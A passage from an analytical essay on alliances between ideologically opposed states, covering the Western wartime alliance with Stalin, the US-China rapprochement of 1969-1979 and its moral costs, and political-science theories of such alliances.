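Many Americans were less willing to help the Soviet Union. Senator Harry Truman suggested helping whichever side was losing, so that Germany and the Soviet Union would kill as many of each other's people as possible, though he added that he did not want Hitler to win under any circumstances. Former president Herbert Hoover warned that aid would help Stalin spread communism. Aid was especially difficult for Catholics to support, because Pope Pius XI had written in 1937 that anyone who wished to save Christian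 civilisation must not collaborate with communism in any undertaking. This was close to the old doctrine of the impious alliance. Roosevelt sent an envoy to the Vatican, and American bishops began to distinguish help for the Russian people from help for communism.

Public opinion may have been more open to the alliance than the opponents suggested. When a survey in January 1939 asked Americans which side they would prefer to win a war between Germany and the Soviet Union, 83 per cent chose the Soviet Union. David Runciman, in The National's *Let's not make a deal*, doubts that this was a moral judgement, since antisemitism was almost certainly more common in the United States than sympathy for communism. He thinks people saw that nobody could deal with a victorious Hitler. His reading fits Walt's emphasis on perceived intentions.

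### The scale of Lend-Lease

Under Lend-Lease, the United States supplied its allies with war materials without immediate payment. Roosevelt extended the programme to the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1941. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet trade commissar, later gave Stalin an account of the deliveries, which the Wilson Center has published. He reported that the United States sent goods worth $5.357 billion and weighing 8.514 million long tons between October 1941 and May 1944. The weight did not include 3,333 aircraft that arrived by air or 92 ships.

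American Lend-Lease aid to the Soviet Union had passed $11 billion by the end of the programme, according to the National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front*. It included 400,000 vehicles, 14,000 aircraft, 13,000 tanks, 4.5 million tons of food and 2.7 million tons of petroleum products. Bessmertny Barak, a Russian site devoted to the victims of Soviet repression, adds $1.7 billion from Britain and $200 million from Canada. By older figures that the site also cites, the United States spent $46 billion on Lend-Lease and gave the British Empire, the ally whose values it shared, $30.3 billion, about three times the $9.8 billion it gave the Soviet Union.

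Soviet writers long put Western aid at 4 per cent of Soviet industrial output, but Bessmertny Barak puts it at 7 per cent or more. Both figures may understate the effect of the aid, because the Soviet Union used its own factories mainly for weapons and relied on imports for some other goods. In an article reprinted by Ornaverum, the historian Boris Sokolov argues that only Lend-Lease kept the Soviet railways from paralysis.

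Western aid came too late to explain how the Soviet Union survived its first winter of war. The American Historical Association's *How Shall Lend-Lease Accounts Be Settled?* (1945), a wartime discussion pamphlet, shows that the United States exported as much under Lend-Lease to all its allies in December 1942 alone as in the nine months of the programme in 1941. The Red Army had stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941, mostly with its own weapons. Western supplies probably did more to help it advance than to save it from defeat.

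Lend-Lease strengthened the Soviet Union in ways the United States could not undo. The Soviet Union used up the food and fuel, but the trucks also carried its troops into Poland and Hungary, and it kept 38,000 imported machine tools for its factories after the war.

### How much of the German army the Soviet Union destroyed

About 80 per cent of the more than five million German military deaths in the war occurred on the eastern front, according to The National Interest's *World War II Facts* (2019). Totals of this size rest largely on the historian Rüdiger Overmans's survey of German personnel files. An essay on the website Operation Barbarossa (2017) calls his survey controversial, and in 2005 the German Red Cross put the total at 4.3 million dead and missing. Even if all the disputed deaths were on the eastern front and were excluded, the east would still account for about three quarters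 of the rest.

The Western Allies had no army on the European mainland from mid-1941 to September 1943, and did not land in northern France until June 1944. For most of that time the Soviet Union fought the bulk of the German army. More than twenty million Soviet citizens died in the war. A Standpoint review of a book by the historian Laurence Rees concludes that the Western Allies could not hope to defeat Hitler without Stalin, and that Stalin could not survive without them. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second. The United States might eventually have defeated Germany alone, perhaps with atomic bombs, but it had none until July 1945, and by then Hitler would have ruled most of Europe for five years.

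However, Stalin would have fought in 1941 even without Churchill's broadcast offer of support, because Hitler had attacked. The alliance added supplies, some coordination of offensives, and a mutual promise not to make peace separately. These were valuable, and a separate peace in 1942 or 1943 might have been disastrous. But anyone who justifies a particular concession to Stalin has to show what that concession added, rather than point to everything the Red Army achieved.

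### Katyn and the Polish government in exile

In the spring of 1940, while Stalin was still cooperating with Hitler, the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers. In April 1943 the Germans announced that they had found some of the graves in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. The Polish government in exile in London, whose soldiers were fighting alongside the British, asked the Red Cross to investigate. Stalin accused the Polish government of helping Hitler and broke off relations with it.

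Churchill and Roosevelt kept quiet about the Katyn massacre. Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, concluded in May 1943 that the Soviets were almost certainly guilty, and wrote that Britain was using its good name to help cover up the killings. Churchill sent O'Malley's dispatch to Roosevelt, but the British government did not publish it.

The murders took place more than a year before the alliance began, so the alliance did not cause them, but it does explain the silence about them. An open quarrel in the spring of 1943, when the Red Army faced another German offensive and there were no Allied troops in France, might have endangered the whole war effort. That was a good reason to keep quiet for a time, but British governments avoided blaming Moscow for decades after Germany's defeat. The Soviet government did not admit responsibility until 1990. During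 the war, Stalin used the breach with the exiled Poles to build up a communist government of his own for Poland.

### Yalta and the position of the armies

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Yalta in Crimea in February 1945. They agreed that Poland would lose its eastern territories to the Soviet Union, and that the communist-led government Stalin had installed would include other Poles and hold free elections. Stalin broke the promise of free elections.

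Much of this was beyond the Western leaders' power to change. As John Gray notes in the *New York Review of Books* (2010), Soviet troops had already occupied Poland and were approaching Berlin, and earlier agreements had settled most of what the three leaders signed. In May 1945 Churchill asked his military chiefs whether British and American forces, reinforced by German troops, could drive the Red Army back. British and American planners soon rejected the idea as unfeasible.

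But the alliance had helped to put the armies where they were. American trucks sped up the Soviet advance, and the British and Americans had chosen to land in France in 1944 rather than earlier. This does not mean they should have given Stalin less, because a slower Red Army would have left millions of people under German occupation for longer, and nobody can say where it would have met the Western armies. Soviet rule over eastern Europe therefore resulted mainly from how Germany was defeated, and only to a small extent from Allied concessions at conferences.

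The Western leaders had more freedom over what they endorsed. Although they could not remove Stalin's government from Poland, they could have declined to help legitimise it. Some of their endorsement seems to have been sincere. After Yalta, Churchill compared himself with Chamberlain, who had trusted Hitler, and told his ministers, "But I don't think I'm wrong about Stalin." In a 2009 lecture at the Carnegie Council, a historian said it was not unreasonable to think that Churchill had appeased Stalin even more than Chamberlain had appeased Hitler.

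Roosevelt also agreed that Stalin should receive southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and rights in Manchuria in return for joining the war against Japan. Soviet troops did not yet hold any of these places. Manchuria belonged to China, an ally whose government had no part in the negotiation.

The alliance ended soon after Germany was no longer a threat. The United States stopped Lend-Lease in 1945, and within two or three years it was organising western Europe against the Soviet Union. Soviet power in eastern Europe lasted until 1989.

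### The people whom Britain and the United States sent back

The forced repatriations depended least on where the armies stood, because Britain or the United States held the people concerned. Gray describes an operation in which the Western Allies returned more than two million people to the Soviet Union between May 1945 and 1947. Most were Soviet soldiers whom the Germans had captured, but some had collaborated with the Nazis, and others had never been Soviet citizens. Many faced prison camps or execution.

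Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, persuaded the Cabinet in 1944 to return Soviet citizens to the Soviet Union. According to an article in the New York Review of Books, the Soviet authorities had not yet demanded anyone's return and denied that many of their citizens were involved. Another minister, Lord Selborne, foresaw that the policy would require force. An agreement at Yalta then formalized the policy.

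One of the worst handovers took place in Austria, where some 50,000 Cossacks had surrendered to the British in May 1945. That figure comes from an IAI piece by Nikolai Tolstoy, a historian who has spent decades accusing the officers and officials responsible. An article in The Spectator (1978) reported that 1,436 of about 2,000 officers in one group were not Soviet nationals, so Britain had no legal duty to hand them over. It also reported that the British 6th Armoured Division let many Cossacks escape, which suggests that commanders had some choice. *Bad Habits*, a review in the London Review of Books, accepts a later inquiry that cleared the men who carried out the handovers, but clearing them does not settle whether the policy was right.

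Eden argued that Britain had to cooperate to recover its own prisoners from camps the Red Army had overrun, and to keep good relations with Moscow. About 25,000 British and American prisoners were in Soviet hands. A defender of the policy, also writing in The Spectator, considered the alliance as a whole more important than the speed of the prisoners' return. The fear for the prisoners was understandable, but Gray reports that the philosopher Avishai Margalit found no evidence that Stalin threatened reprisals or that a refusal would have ended the alliance. Eden also adopted the policy before the Soviets made the demand it was supposed to satisfy, and the largest handovers took place after Germany had surrendered, so the need to defeat Hitler explains this concession less well than any of the others.

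### The lesser evil, necessity and dirty hands

The simplest defence of the alliance is that Stalin was the lesser evil. *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil*, a philosophical article, describes the underlying problem as whether to do a lesser evil ourselves to prevent someone else from doing a greater one. In 1941, the argument depended on how one compared the two regimes. Judged by how many people each had killed by then, Stalin's was worse. Margalit attributes about six million deaths to the famine of 1932 and 1933 alone, and about 700,000 to the purge of 1937 and 1938.

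A better comparison is between what each ruler would probably have done after winning. Hitler had conquered most of western Europe and was beginning to exterminate the Jews, and a German victory in the east would have left Britain in great danger. A Soviet victory threatened eastern Europe most directly. This made the choice fairly clear for a British government, but much less clear for Poles and Lithuanians, who had suffered under both regimes and expected to live under one of them. The Nazis' plans for both peoples were nevertheless worse than Stalin's.

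Britain had other options in June 1941, such as letting the two dictators fight without helping either, but these would have carried a serious risk of a German victory. The argument from necessity, that there was no real choice, is therefore a strong one for fighting Germany together with the Soviet Union and for sending it supplies. It does not automatically justify everything one partner asked of the other. Eden also appealed to necessity for the repatriations, but the facts do not support him there.

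The political theorist Michael Walzer gave the classic account of "dirty hands" in a 1973 essay. He argued that a politician is sometimes right to do something that remains morally wrong, and should then feel guilty and accept blame. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) applies the idea to agreements. A dirty compromise is one that people ought to make even though it involves wrongdoing. Some philosophers distinguish this from a rotten compromise, which they hold people should never make.

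This describes the silence over Katyn better than simply calling it the lesser evil does. If keeping quiet in 1943 was both right and a wrong to the Poles, then the British still owed them something, at least the truth after the war. But a leader's guilt does not show that the act was necessary. An article on the History News Network makes a similar complaint about debates on terrorism, in which people call unsavoury methods "lesser evils" and so assume what they need to prove.

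### Margalit on the alliance and on Yalta

In a talk about his book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) defined a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat human beings as human. He said that people must avoid rotten compromises "come what may". Such agreements usually harm a third party.

An agreement can also be rotten because of who signs it. Margalit (2006) argues in the lectures *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* that this was the trouble with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. A decent German government might have had an arguable case for the same demand. But Margalit calls Hitler's regime "radical evil" because it rejected the idea of a shared humanity on which all morality depends, and he considers any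 pact with such a regime rotten, whatever its terms.

Margalit thinks Stalin's evil was different in kind from Hitler's. Stalin's regime was cruel and humiliating, but it kept, in a perverse form, the ideal of a classless society for all humanity. So in Margalit's view Churchill was right to ally with Stalin against Hitler, even though Stalin had killed more people by then. He considers the Yalta agreement rotten because its terms accepted Stalin's cruel and humiliating rule over eastern Europe and made the forced repatriations possible. He condemns it even though, on Gray's account, the West could not have changed the situation there.

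Gray agrees with these verdicts but rejects the distinction behind them. He notes that Lenin, the founder of the Soviet state, spoke of cleaning Russia of "vermin", by which he meant the rich and others, and ordered the public hanging of at least a hundred better-off peasants. Lenin did not think morality applied to such people. Gray concludes that communism and Nazism were both radically evil, and that Churchill chose correctly between them. Runciman objects that Margalit gives too much weight to good intentions, which any tyrant can claim. It is also not obvious why someone whom Stalin starved should care that he believed in a better future for humanity. It is easier to show that Hitler and Stalin would have treated the rest of Europe differently than to show that they differed in their relation to morality, and the difference in treatment supports the alliance about as well.

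A reviewer in Commonweal objects to Margalit that if accepting Stalin is justified because Hitler was worse, a government can justify accepting almost anyone by finding a worse enemy. Recognising a regime and negotiating with it may help to maintain it, and Lend-Lease certainly helped to maintain Stalin's. Margalit's rule against agreements that maintain inhuman regimes would then forbid the alliance he defends, unless the rule makes an exception for fighting even worse regimes.

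Margalit had partly accepted this in his lectures. He admitted that "come what may" was an overstatement, and allowed one exception, for a compromise that prevents "much worse cruelty and humiliation". Peace, profit or an advantage over a rival would not justify an exception. He also argued that a compromise should not leave anyone under systematic cruelty for longer than a generation, unless it is the only way to prevent something much worse.

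His exception applies to an agreement, not to a partner, so it does not justify everything one later does with that partner. In 1941 helping Stalin was plausibly a way to prevent much worse cruelty. By February 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and recognising Stalin's Polish government did little to hasten it. Sending prisoners back against their will after the German surrender prevented no greater cruelty. Soviet rule over eastern Europe lasted more than forty years, well beyond the limit of a generation, although Churchill may not have expected that when he signed.

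The exception still leaves governments to judge whether an enemy is much worse, and frightened governments tend to think so. Margalit knows how easily people misuse the comparison with Hitler, and he retells the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's story about a man who beats a whistling kettle because he hates steam locomotives and thinks one has to kill them while they are young. The *Commonweal* reviewer doubts that lessons from the war against Nazism apply to ordinary conflicts, since defeating Hitler mattered so much that it seemed to permit almost any agreement. A government that wants a brutal ally against a less extreme enemy would need much better evidence of the danger than Churchill needed in June 1941.

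## The United States and China against the Soviet Union, 1969 to 1979

The Soviet Union came out of the war against Hitler in control of half of Europe, and the United States soon wanted help against its former ally. After 1969 it found help in communist China, a country it had fought in Korea and refused to recognise. The two governments formed a tacit partnership but never signed an alliance. The partnership fits Resnick's definition of an alliance of convenience, and it led to full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979.

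The American and Chinese governments had values about as opposed as those of any two governments of the time. Mao Zedong's policies had caused a famine around 1960 that killed tens of millions of people, and his Cultural Revolution was still under way when contacts began.

### The border fighting of 1969

China and the Soviet Union had been allies since 1950, but by the early 1960s they were quarrelling over doctrine, leadership of the communist world and Moscow's refusal to help China build nuclear weapons. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed dozens of men. The Soviets retaliated on 15 March. Burr (2001), introducing declassified papers for the National Security Archive, concludes that the Chinese apparently started the clash in response to earlier Soviet provocations.

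On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. A few years earlier the Americans had sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme. The State Department thought the question was a curiosity and put the chance of an attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed and wrote in a margin that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

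China's leaders also took the danger seriously. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), they put their nuclear forces on full alert, for the only time so far, and had left Beijing by October. Border talks opened that month. Nobody without access to the Soviet archives knows whether Moscow was planning a strike or only trying to frighten the Chinese into negotiating.

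Some Americans saw an advantage in letting the two communist powers fight. William Hyland, on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited war between them would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might remove the problem of Chinese nuclear weapons. Academic consultants to the State Department replied that a Soviet attack would strengthen Mao and destabilise both Asia and Europe. The China scholar Allen Whiting told Kissinger in August that China now needed the United States to balance the Soviets. Burr thinks this briefing significantly influenced Kissinger.

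Two of Mao's marshals, Chen Yi and Ye Jianying, had reached the same conclusion. Mao had asked them and two others to report on world politics, and they proposed playing "the card of the United States" against Moscow. Walt's theory explains this better than the idea that countries oppose the strongest state. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had an army on China's border and was asking other governments about nuclear strikes.

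### From the secret visit to diplomatic relations

Nixon had wanted a new relationship with China since before he took office, partly to open another front against the Soviet Union. Burr (2002) describes how Nixon and Kissinger sent messages through Romania, through a French acquaintance of Kissinger's and through Yahya Khan, the president of Pakistan. In April 1971, word came back through Yahya that Mao and his premier, Zhou Enlai, were willing to receive an American envoy or Nixon himself. Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing in July, and Nixon followed openly in February 1972.

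Both sides openly acknowledged their political differences. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972), the official record of Nixon's meeting with Mao, records Nixon saying that a nation's internal philosophy mattered less than its policy towards other countries. Drafting a joint statement was harder. According to the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communiqué* (2013), Kissinger told Zhou that no American president could sign a document calling revolution "the irresistible trend of history". Those words appear in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972), but only in a passage that gives the Chinese view, and the United States stated its own view separately.

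The communiqué contained one clause on the balance of power. Both countries promised not to seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and declared that they opposed any other country's efforts to establish it. Galubitz points out that the text never defines the region. The clause did not name the Soviet Union, although everyone knew which country China meant, and it did not oblige either party to act if a third country sought hegemony.

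Practical cooperation had already begun. On 23 February, while Nixon was still in Beijing, Kissinger gave Ye and Vice Foreign Minister Qiao Guanhua secret American intelligence about Soviet forces on China's border.

After that, progress slowed for several years. Washington still recognised the government on Taiwan as the government of China, and Beijing would not exchange ambassadors until that changed. Nixon resigned in 1974, and his successor, Gerald Ford, could not break with Taiwan without angering conservatives in his own party. A 1975 options paper in the Ford Presidential Library discussed postponing Ford's visit to Beijing indefinitely, making a "sustaining" visit or normalising relations fully. Ford chose to go, but Kissinger told the American mission in Beijing, in *Demarche to the Chinese on the President's Visit*, that Ford had decided to lower the visit's profile. Haas attributes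 part of the delay to ideology.

President Jimmy Carter completed the normalization of relations with China at the end of 1978. When the United States lost its listening posts in Iran in the 1979 revolution, China agreed to host replacements in its far west to monitor Soviet missile tests. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the United States also began to allow sales of advanced technology and some military equipment to China.

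### What the partnership did to Soviet power

Nixon and Kissinger expected the opening to China to restrain the Soviet Union in two ways. A hostile China would keep Soviet divisions in the east, far from Western Europe. And if the United States could talk to both communist powers while they could hardly talk to each other, each would have a reason to please Washington.

The CIA's *The Soviet Buildup Against China* reported that Soviet ground forces opposite China already outnumbered those in Eastern Europe. In *The Share of the Soviet Defense Effort Attributable to Meeting the PRC*, a secret estimate for the Defense Intelligence Agency, Ashton (1977) counted 16 Soviet divisions along the Chinese border in 1964, 40 in 1972 and 41 in 1976. Over the same period, the share of Soviet defence spending directed at China rose from about 5 per cent to about 12, then fell to about 11.

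These figures show that most of the build-up came before Nixon went to Beijing. China accounted for about 30 per cent of the growth in Soviet military spending between 1964 and 1972, but less than 5 per cent in the next five years, when Soviet effort against the United States and NATO grew faster. Ashton also found that the forces facing China were cheaper than average and got new equipment later, and that very little of the growth in missiles, the navy and weapons research was related to China. His percentages are less certain than the dates of the deployments, because they rest on judgements about what each force was for, and he admitted that his method largely determined the answer.

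Soviet forces in the east still mattered to NATO's planners. Wilson, in *China limits Russian deployment*, reported in October 1978 that the International Institute for Strategic Studies had cut its estimate of the Soviet divisions able to reinforce the Warsaw Pact in a European war from 141 to 99, mainly because Moscow had to defend its border with China. But Moscow had been guarding that border since the 1960s, so the Sino-Soviet quarrel would probably have tied down most of these divisions even if Nixon had not gone to China.

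A defender of the opening can reply that without American support a frightened China might have come to terms with Moscow, which could then have moved the divisions west. This is possible, since Zhou was reportedly ready to make some concessions over the border in 1969, but it is hard to test because Mao remained hostile to Moscow until he died in 1976.

American leverage is easier to see in Soviet diplomacy. In October 1971 Kissinger told Nixon that a good reception in China and a decent communiqué would put him "in business with the Russians", according to the official record in *China, October 1971–February 1972*. By then Moscow had agreed to a summit after months of delay. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed agreements limiting nuclear missiles. The Soviets probably moved faster because they feared a Sino-American understanding, though they also wanted trade,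 grain and a limit on missile defences.

The United States had less leverage over the war in Vietnam. Kissinger said on 14 February 1972 that North Vietnam was "terrified" that Beijing and Moscow would not let it spoil their new relations with Washington, according to the transcript of Nixon's tapes in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Six weeks later North Vietnam launched a huge offensive. Nixon responded by bombing the North and mining its harbours, and neither Moscow nor Beijing broke with him over it. That helped Washington somewhat, but Teaching American History's *Joint Statement Following Discussions with Leaders of the People's Republic of China* notes that Nixon's trip to China did not get the United States the peace terms it wanted.

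Historians disagree about the opening's total effect. The introduction to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* says that it "enormously enhanced" Washington's strategic position, but traces one root of the Soviet collapse to 1968 and 1969, during the quarrel between the communist powers and before Kissinger's first visit to Beijing. *"Playing a Game," Finding a "Lever"*, a study of the Nixon administration's diplomacy, finds that this diplomacy worked less by crudely playing the two powers off against each other than by influencing what their leaders felt and believed. If so, the opening mostly made the Soviets worry more about China, which was already their enemy.

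### East Pakistan, 1971

On 25 March 1971 the Pakistani army began a campaign of mass killing in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where a party seeking autonomy had won a national majority. Estimates of the dead range from about 300,000 to the three million that Bangladesh claims. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, reported the killings to Washington. In a cable, he and his staff protested Washington's silence and called the killings genocide.

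Yahya's army began the killings while Nixon and Kissinger were waiting for him to relay an answer from Beijing. The National Security Archive quotes their wish not to "get [the] West Pakistanis turned against us" and attributes it partly to the secret channel. They assured Yahya that they would do nothing to embarrass him, according to papers quoted in Niaz's *When America Looked the Other Way*. By mid-August, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, put the number of refugees at about seven million.

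Kissinger defended the policy in his memoirs. According to *Superpower Relations*, which examines his account, he wanted to keep the channel open until his trip in July and to avoid encouraging separatists in an allied country. The first reason partly justifies the policy in the spring of 1971, but it soon weakened. Washington had tried other routes to Beijing, and after July it no longer needed Pakistan's. In November the White House was sending its messages through an American military attaché and the Chinese ambassador in Paris, as the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972* shows.

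The United States kept supporting Pakistan anyway, partly because Nixon wanted to show Beijing that America stood by its allies. When India went to war in December to end the crisis, he and Kissinger suggested that China intervene militarily on Pakistan's side, according to the National Security Archive's *Nixon/Kissinger Saw India as "Soviet Stooge" in 1971 South Asia Crisis* (2005). China did not intervene, and Nixon later complained that it had been "timid".

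*A Critical Assessment of Gary Bass's The Blood Telegram* (Akram, 2021) summarises the historian Gary Bass's charge that Nixon's government did not even reprimand Yahya's regime. The killing in East Pakistan was still going on, and the United States was supplying the government responsible with aid and some arms. A reprimand, or a threat to cut off aid, might therefore have saved lives, though nobody can say how many. By contrast, Churchill and Roosevelt kept silent about Katyn three years after the murders, when no protest could help the victims.

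### Taiwan and Cambodia

The United States had a defence treaty with the government on Taiwan. At his first meeting with Zhou in July 1971, Kissinger said that the United States did not support an independent Taiwan or a policy of two Chinas, and promised that it would withdraw two thirds of its forces from the island once the Vietnam War ended. He wrote in his memoirs that they had mentioned Taiwan only briefly, but Burr found that the subject takes up about nine of the 46 pages in the American record of the meeting.

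In the communiqué, the United States said it did not challenge the position of Chinese on both sides of the strait that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVII* records that Taiwan's ambassador, James Shen, had to ask Kissinger afterwards what this meant. In 1979 Washington broke off formal relations with Taiwan and ended the defence treaty, although Congress passed a law providing for further arms sales. Taiwan's rulers governed under martial law, so most of its people had no say in either Taipei or Washington. They lost less than the Bengalis did, because they kept their separate government and later made it democratic, but they still live under the threat of invasion and no longer have the treaty.

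The partnership harmed Cambodians just as it became formal. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot and supported by China, caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million people. Vietnam, a Soviet ally, invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and put a new government in power. China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, and in September the United Nations General Assembly took up the question of who should represent Cambodia.

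In that debate, recorded in the United Nations' *4th Plenary Meeting* (1979), Hungary argued that the credentials of Pol Pot's delegation were void because his government had fallen. The Assembly accepted them, with the United States and China voting in favour. A year later it did so again by 74 votes to 35, with 32 abstentions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pol Pot's delegation seated again by UN* (1980). The Khmer Rouge kept the seat for about a decade, sharing it from 1982 with two other groups in a coalition.

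Those who voted for the delegation argued that the Assembly should not reward an invasion by recognising a government that a foreign army had installed. The principle is serious, particularly for small states with large neighbours, but it did not require seating Pol Pot. Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's former ruler, made this point to American diplomats in Beijing, as recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in China to the Department of State*. France had abstained and India wanted to leave the seat empty. Either course would have denied Vietnam the seat without giving it to the men responsible for the killings. The American vote is therefore hard to defend as necessary, though it pleased China and weakened a Soviet ally.

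### Whether the United States built up its next rival

Kissinger expected the partnership to be temporary. The South China Morning Post column *Kissinger insight missing big picture over Taiwan* quotes him as telling Nixon in 1972 that the United States would have to lean towards the Chinese against the Russians for the next 15 years, but that in 20 years a wise successor would do the reverse. He was right about the rivalry, since China is now the United States' main rival in trade, military power and AI. Critics of the opening to China say that American policy helped to create that rivalry.

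They have a good deal of evidence. The opening ended China's isolation, and American support made it safer for Mao's successor, Deng Xiaoping, to put the economy ahead of the army. From 1980 China could sell to the United States at the same low tariffs as most countries. Its students entered American universities in large numbers, and its armed forces bought American radars, torpedoes and aircraft electronics until Washington stopped the sales after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. China could not have bought or learned much of this so easily from anyone else, and the United States could not take back what China had learned. The political scientist John Mearsheimer has called the later policy of engagement possibly the worst strategic blunder of any country in recent history.

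China's growth, however, had mainly domestic causes. It took off after December 1978, when Deng's government began letting farming families sell part of their crops for their own profit, tolerating private business and opening special zones to foreign companies. Much of the early foreign investment came through Hong Kong. China had been on friendly terms with Washington since 1972 without any comparable boom, which suggests that the opening to the United States alone would have changed little. But China's economy grew by exporting, and it would have grown more slowly without the American market.

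The other reply is that the decision must be judged by what Nixon and Kissinger knew. In 1972 China was one of the poorest countries in the world, while the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and was approaching parity with the United States. Few people imagined that China could become the world's second-largest economy within forty years. Kissinger's remark complicates this defence, because he did foresee that China would become an adversary. But a rivalry expected in twenty years was not a good reason to refuse help against a much stronger existing rival.

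That defence works better for the opening to China than for what came later. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and much of the trade and investment that made China a great power came after that. In 2000 Congress made low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year. Supporters of these decisions hoped for profit and a freer China, since there was no longer a Soviet Union to balance. Under Kissinger's timetable, the United States should have been leaning towards Moscow by then. It befriended Russia for a time in the 1990s, but it also kept strengthening China.

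## When ideological enemies ally, and how often balancing works

France, Britain and the United States each allied with a power whose values they rejected. These alliances are famous because they were large and controversial, so they are a poor guide to how often such alliances form or how often anyone stops a dominant power. Political scientists have compared many more cases to find out.

### Regime vulnerability and ideological distance

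Two states that fear the same enemy have a reason to ally even if they detest each other's principles. Haas (2021) argues in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* that whether they do depends partly on regime vulnerability, meaning how susceptible a state is to ideological change at home, and partly on the pattern of ideological distances between the states.

Vulnerability matters because an alliance affects a country's domestic politics. A government that praises a foreign regime as a partner makes that regime's local admirers more respectable. A secure government can tolerate this, but one that fears revolution may worry more about the partner's sympathisers than about the enemy's army. If a large party in the small republic's parliament wanted to copy the neighbouring dictatorship, the ministers might hesitate to invite the dictator's officers into the capital, even with the empire's troops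 at the border.

Whether leaders will ally with an ideological opponent depends partly on how its ideology compares with the enemy's. If they find the enemy's ideology at least as repugnant as the partner's, they have no ideological reason to spare the enemy. If the enemy is ideologically closer to them, an alliance means helping the regime they hate more against the one they hate less, and they will be tempted to believe they can come to terms with the enemy.

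An alliance is therefore most likely when a secure government dislikes the enemy's ideology at least as much as the partner's, and least likely when a vulnerable government dislikes the partner's ideology more. In the other cases, one factor favors an alliance and the other discourages it. A secure government that dislikes the partner's ideology more may still ally with that partner if the military danger is great enough, though probably late. A vulnerable government that dislikes the enemy's ideology more still has to fear the partner's followers at home, so any alliance it makes is likely to be fragile.

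The theory fits Britain and France's failure to ally fully with the Soviet Union between 1933 and 1939. Many conservatives in both countries disliked communism more than fascism, and French conservatives feared revolution at home, especially after the mass strikes of 1936. France signed a pact with the Soviet Union in 1935 but never added the military terms needed to make it effective.

The same factors delayed but did not prevent a Sino-American alliance between 1972 and 1979. In Mao's last years, Chinese radicals treated capitalist influence as a threat to the revolution. Their defeat after his death in 1976 removed one obstacle to closer relations, though China also waited for the United States to give way over Taiwan.

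Turkey's secular generals built an alliance with Israel in the 1990s, but it broke down in 2009 and 2010. A party with Islamist roots had governed Turkey since 2002. The party was ideologically further from Israel than the generals had been, and it saw the generals and their allies as a danger to its survival.

The Turkish case also has a simpler explanation. Israel and Turkey had cooperated partly against Syria, and Turkey settled its main quarrel with Syria in 1998. With less to fear from Syria, Turkey needed Israel less, whatever its government's ideology. Haas's variables are most useful where the common danger stayed the same while the willingness to ally changed, as arguably happened in China.

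Ideological distance is also hard to measure, because people in the same country disagree about it. According to *The Ideological Peace* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, people feel less threatened by foreign countries that share their left-wing or right-wing ideology, and are less willing to support sanctions or force against them. An election can therefore change which foreign power seems ideologically closer. A shared ideology doesn't guarantee friendship either. The Soviet Union and China were both communist, but they fell out in the 1960s.

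### Why the stronger partner often gets poor terms

Neorealists such as Waltz, who explain outcomes mainly by relative power, would expect the United States to have bargained successfully with its weaker allies after 1945. Theorists of "two-level games", in which a leader negotiates with foreigners and domestic opponents at the same time, would expect the same result because a president who can truthfully say that Congress will reject a weak agreement is in a good position to demand a better one.

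Resnick argues that domestic constraints had the opposite effect in alliances of convenience. A president who wants to help a hostile dictatorship has to win over a sceptical Congress and public, so he portrays the dictator as favourably as he can. After that, he can hardly threaten to punish the dictator without admitting that his critics were right. The dictator knows this, so he has less reason to take the threats seriously.

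Resnick (2019) tested the theory on the American alliances with China, Pakistan and Iraq, and found that otherwise hardline presidents bargained weakly in all three. For example, they put little pressure on China over its ballistic missile sales. In a comparison case, the American alliance with Britain between 1950 and 1953, presidents didn't have to pretend that their ally was better than it was, so they were freer to quarrel with it.

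Another possible explanation is that the United States needed these partners too much. *Not at Any Price* (Bolsinger 2021), a study of secret intelligence cooperation between the United States and Pakistan in the 1950s and 1960s, finds that each side's leverage depended on how much it relied on the other. If that also held in the 1980s, a president might have bargained weakly with a dictator even if nobody at home objected to him.

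### Pakistan's nuclear programme

In April 1979 President Carter cut off most American aid to Pakistan because it was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The most practical route for sending weapons to the Afghan resistance ran through Pakistan, then under the military rule of Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Zia $3.2 billion in military and economic aid over six years and agreed to sell him F-16 fighters. Congress suspended the law under which Carter had cut off aid.

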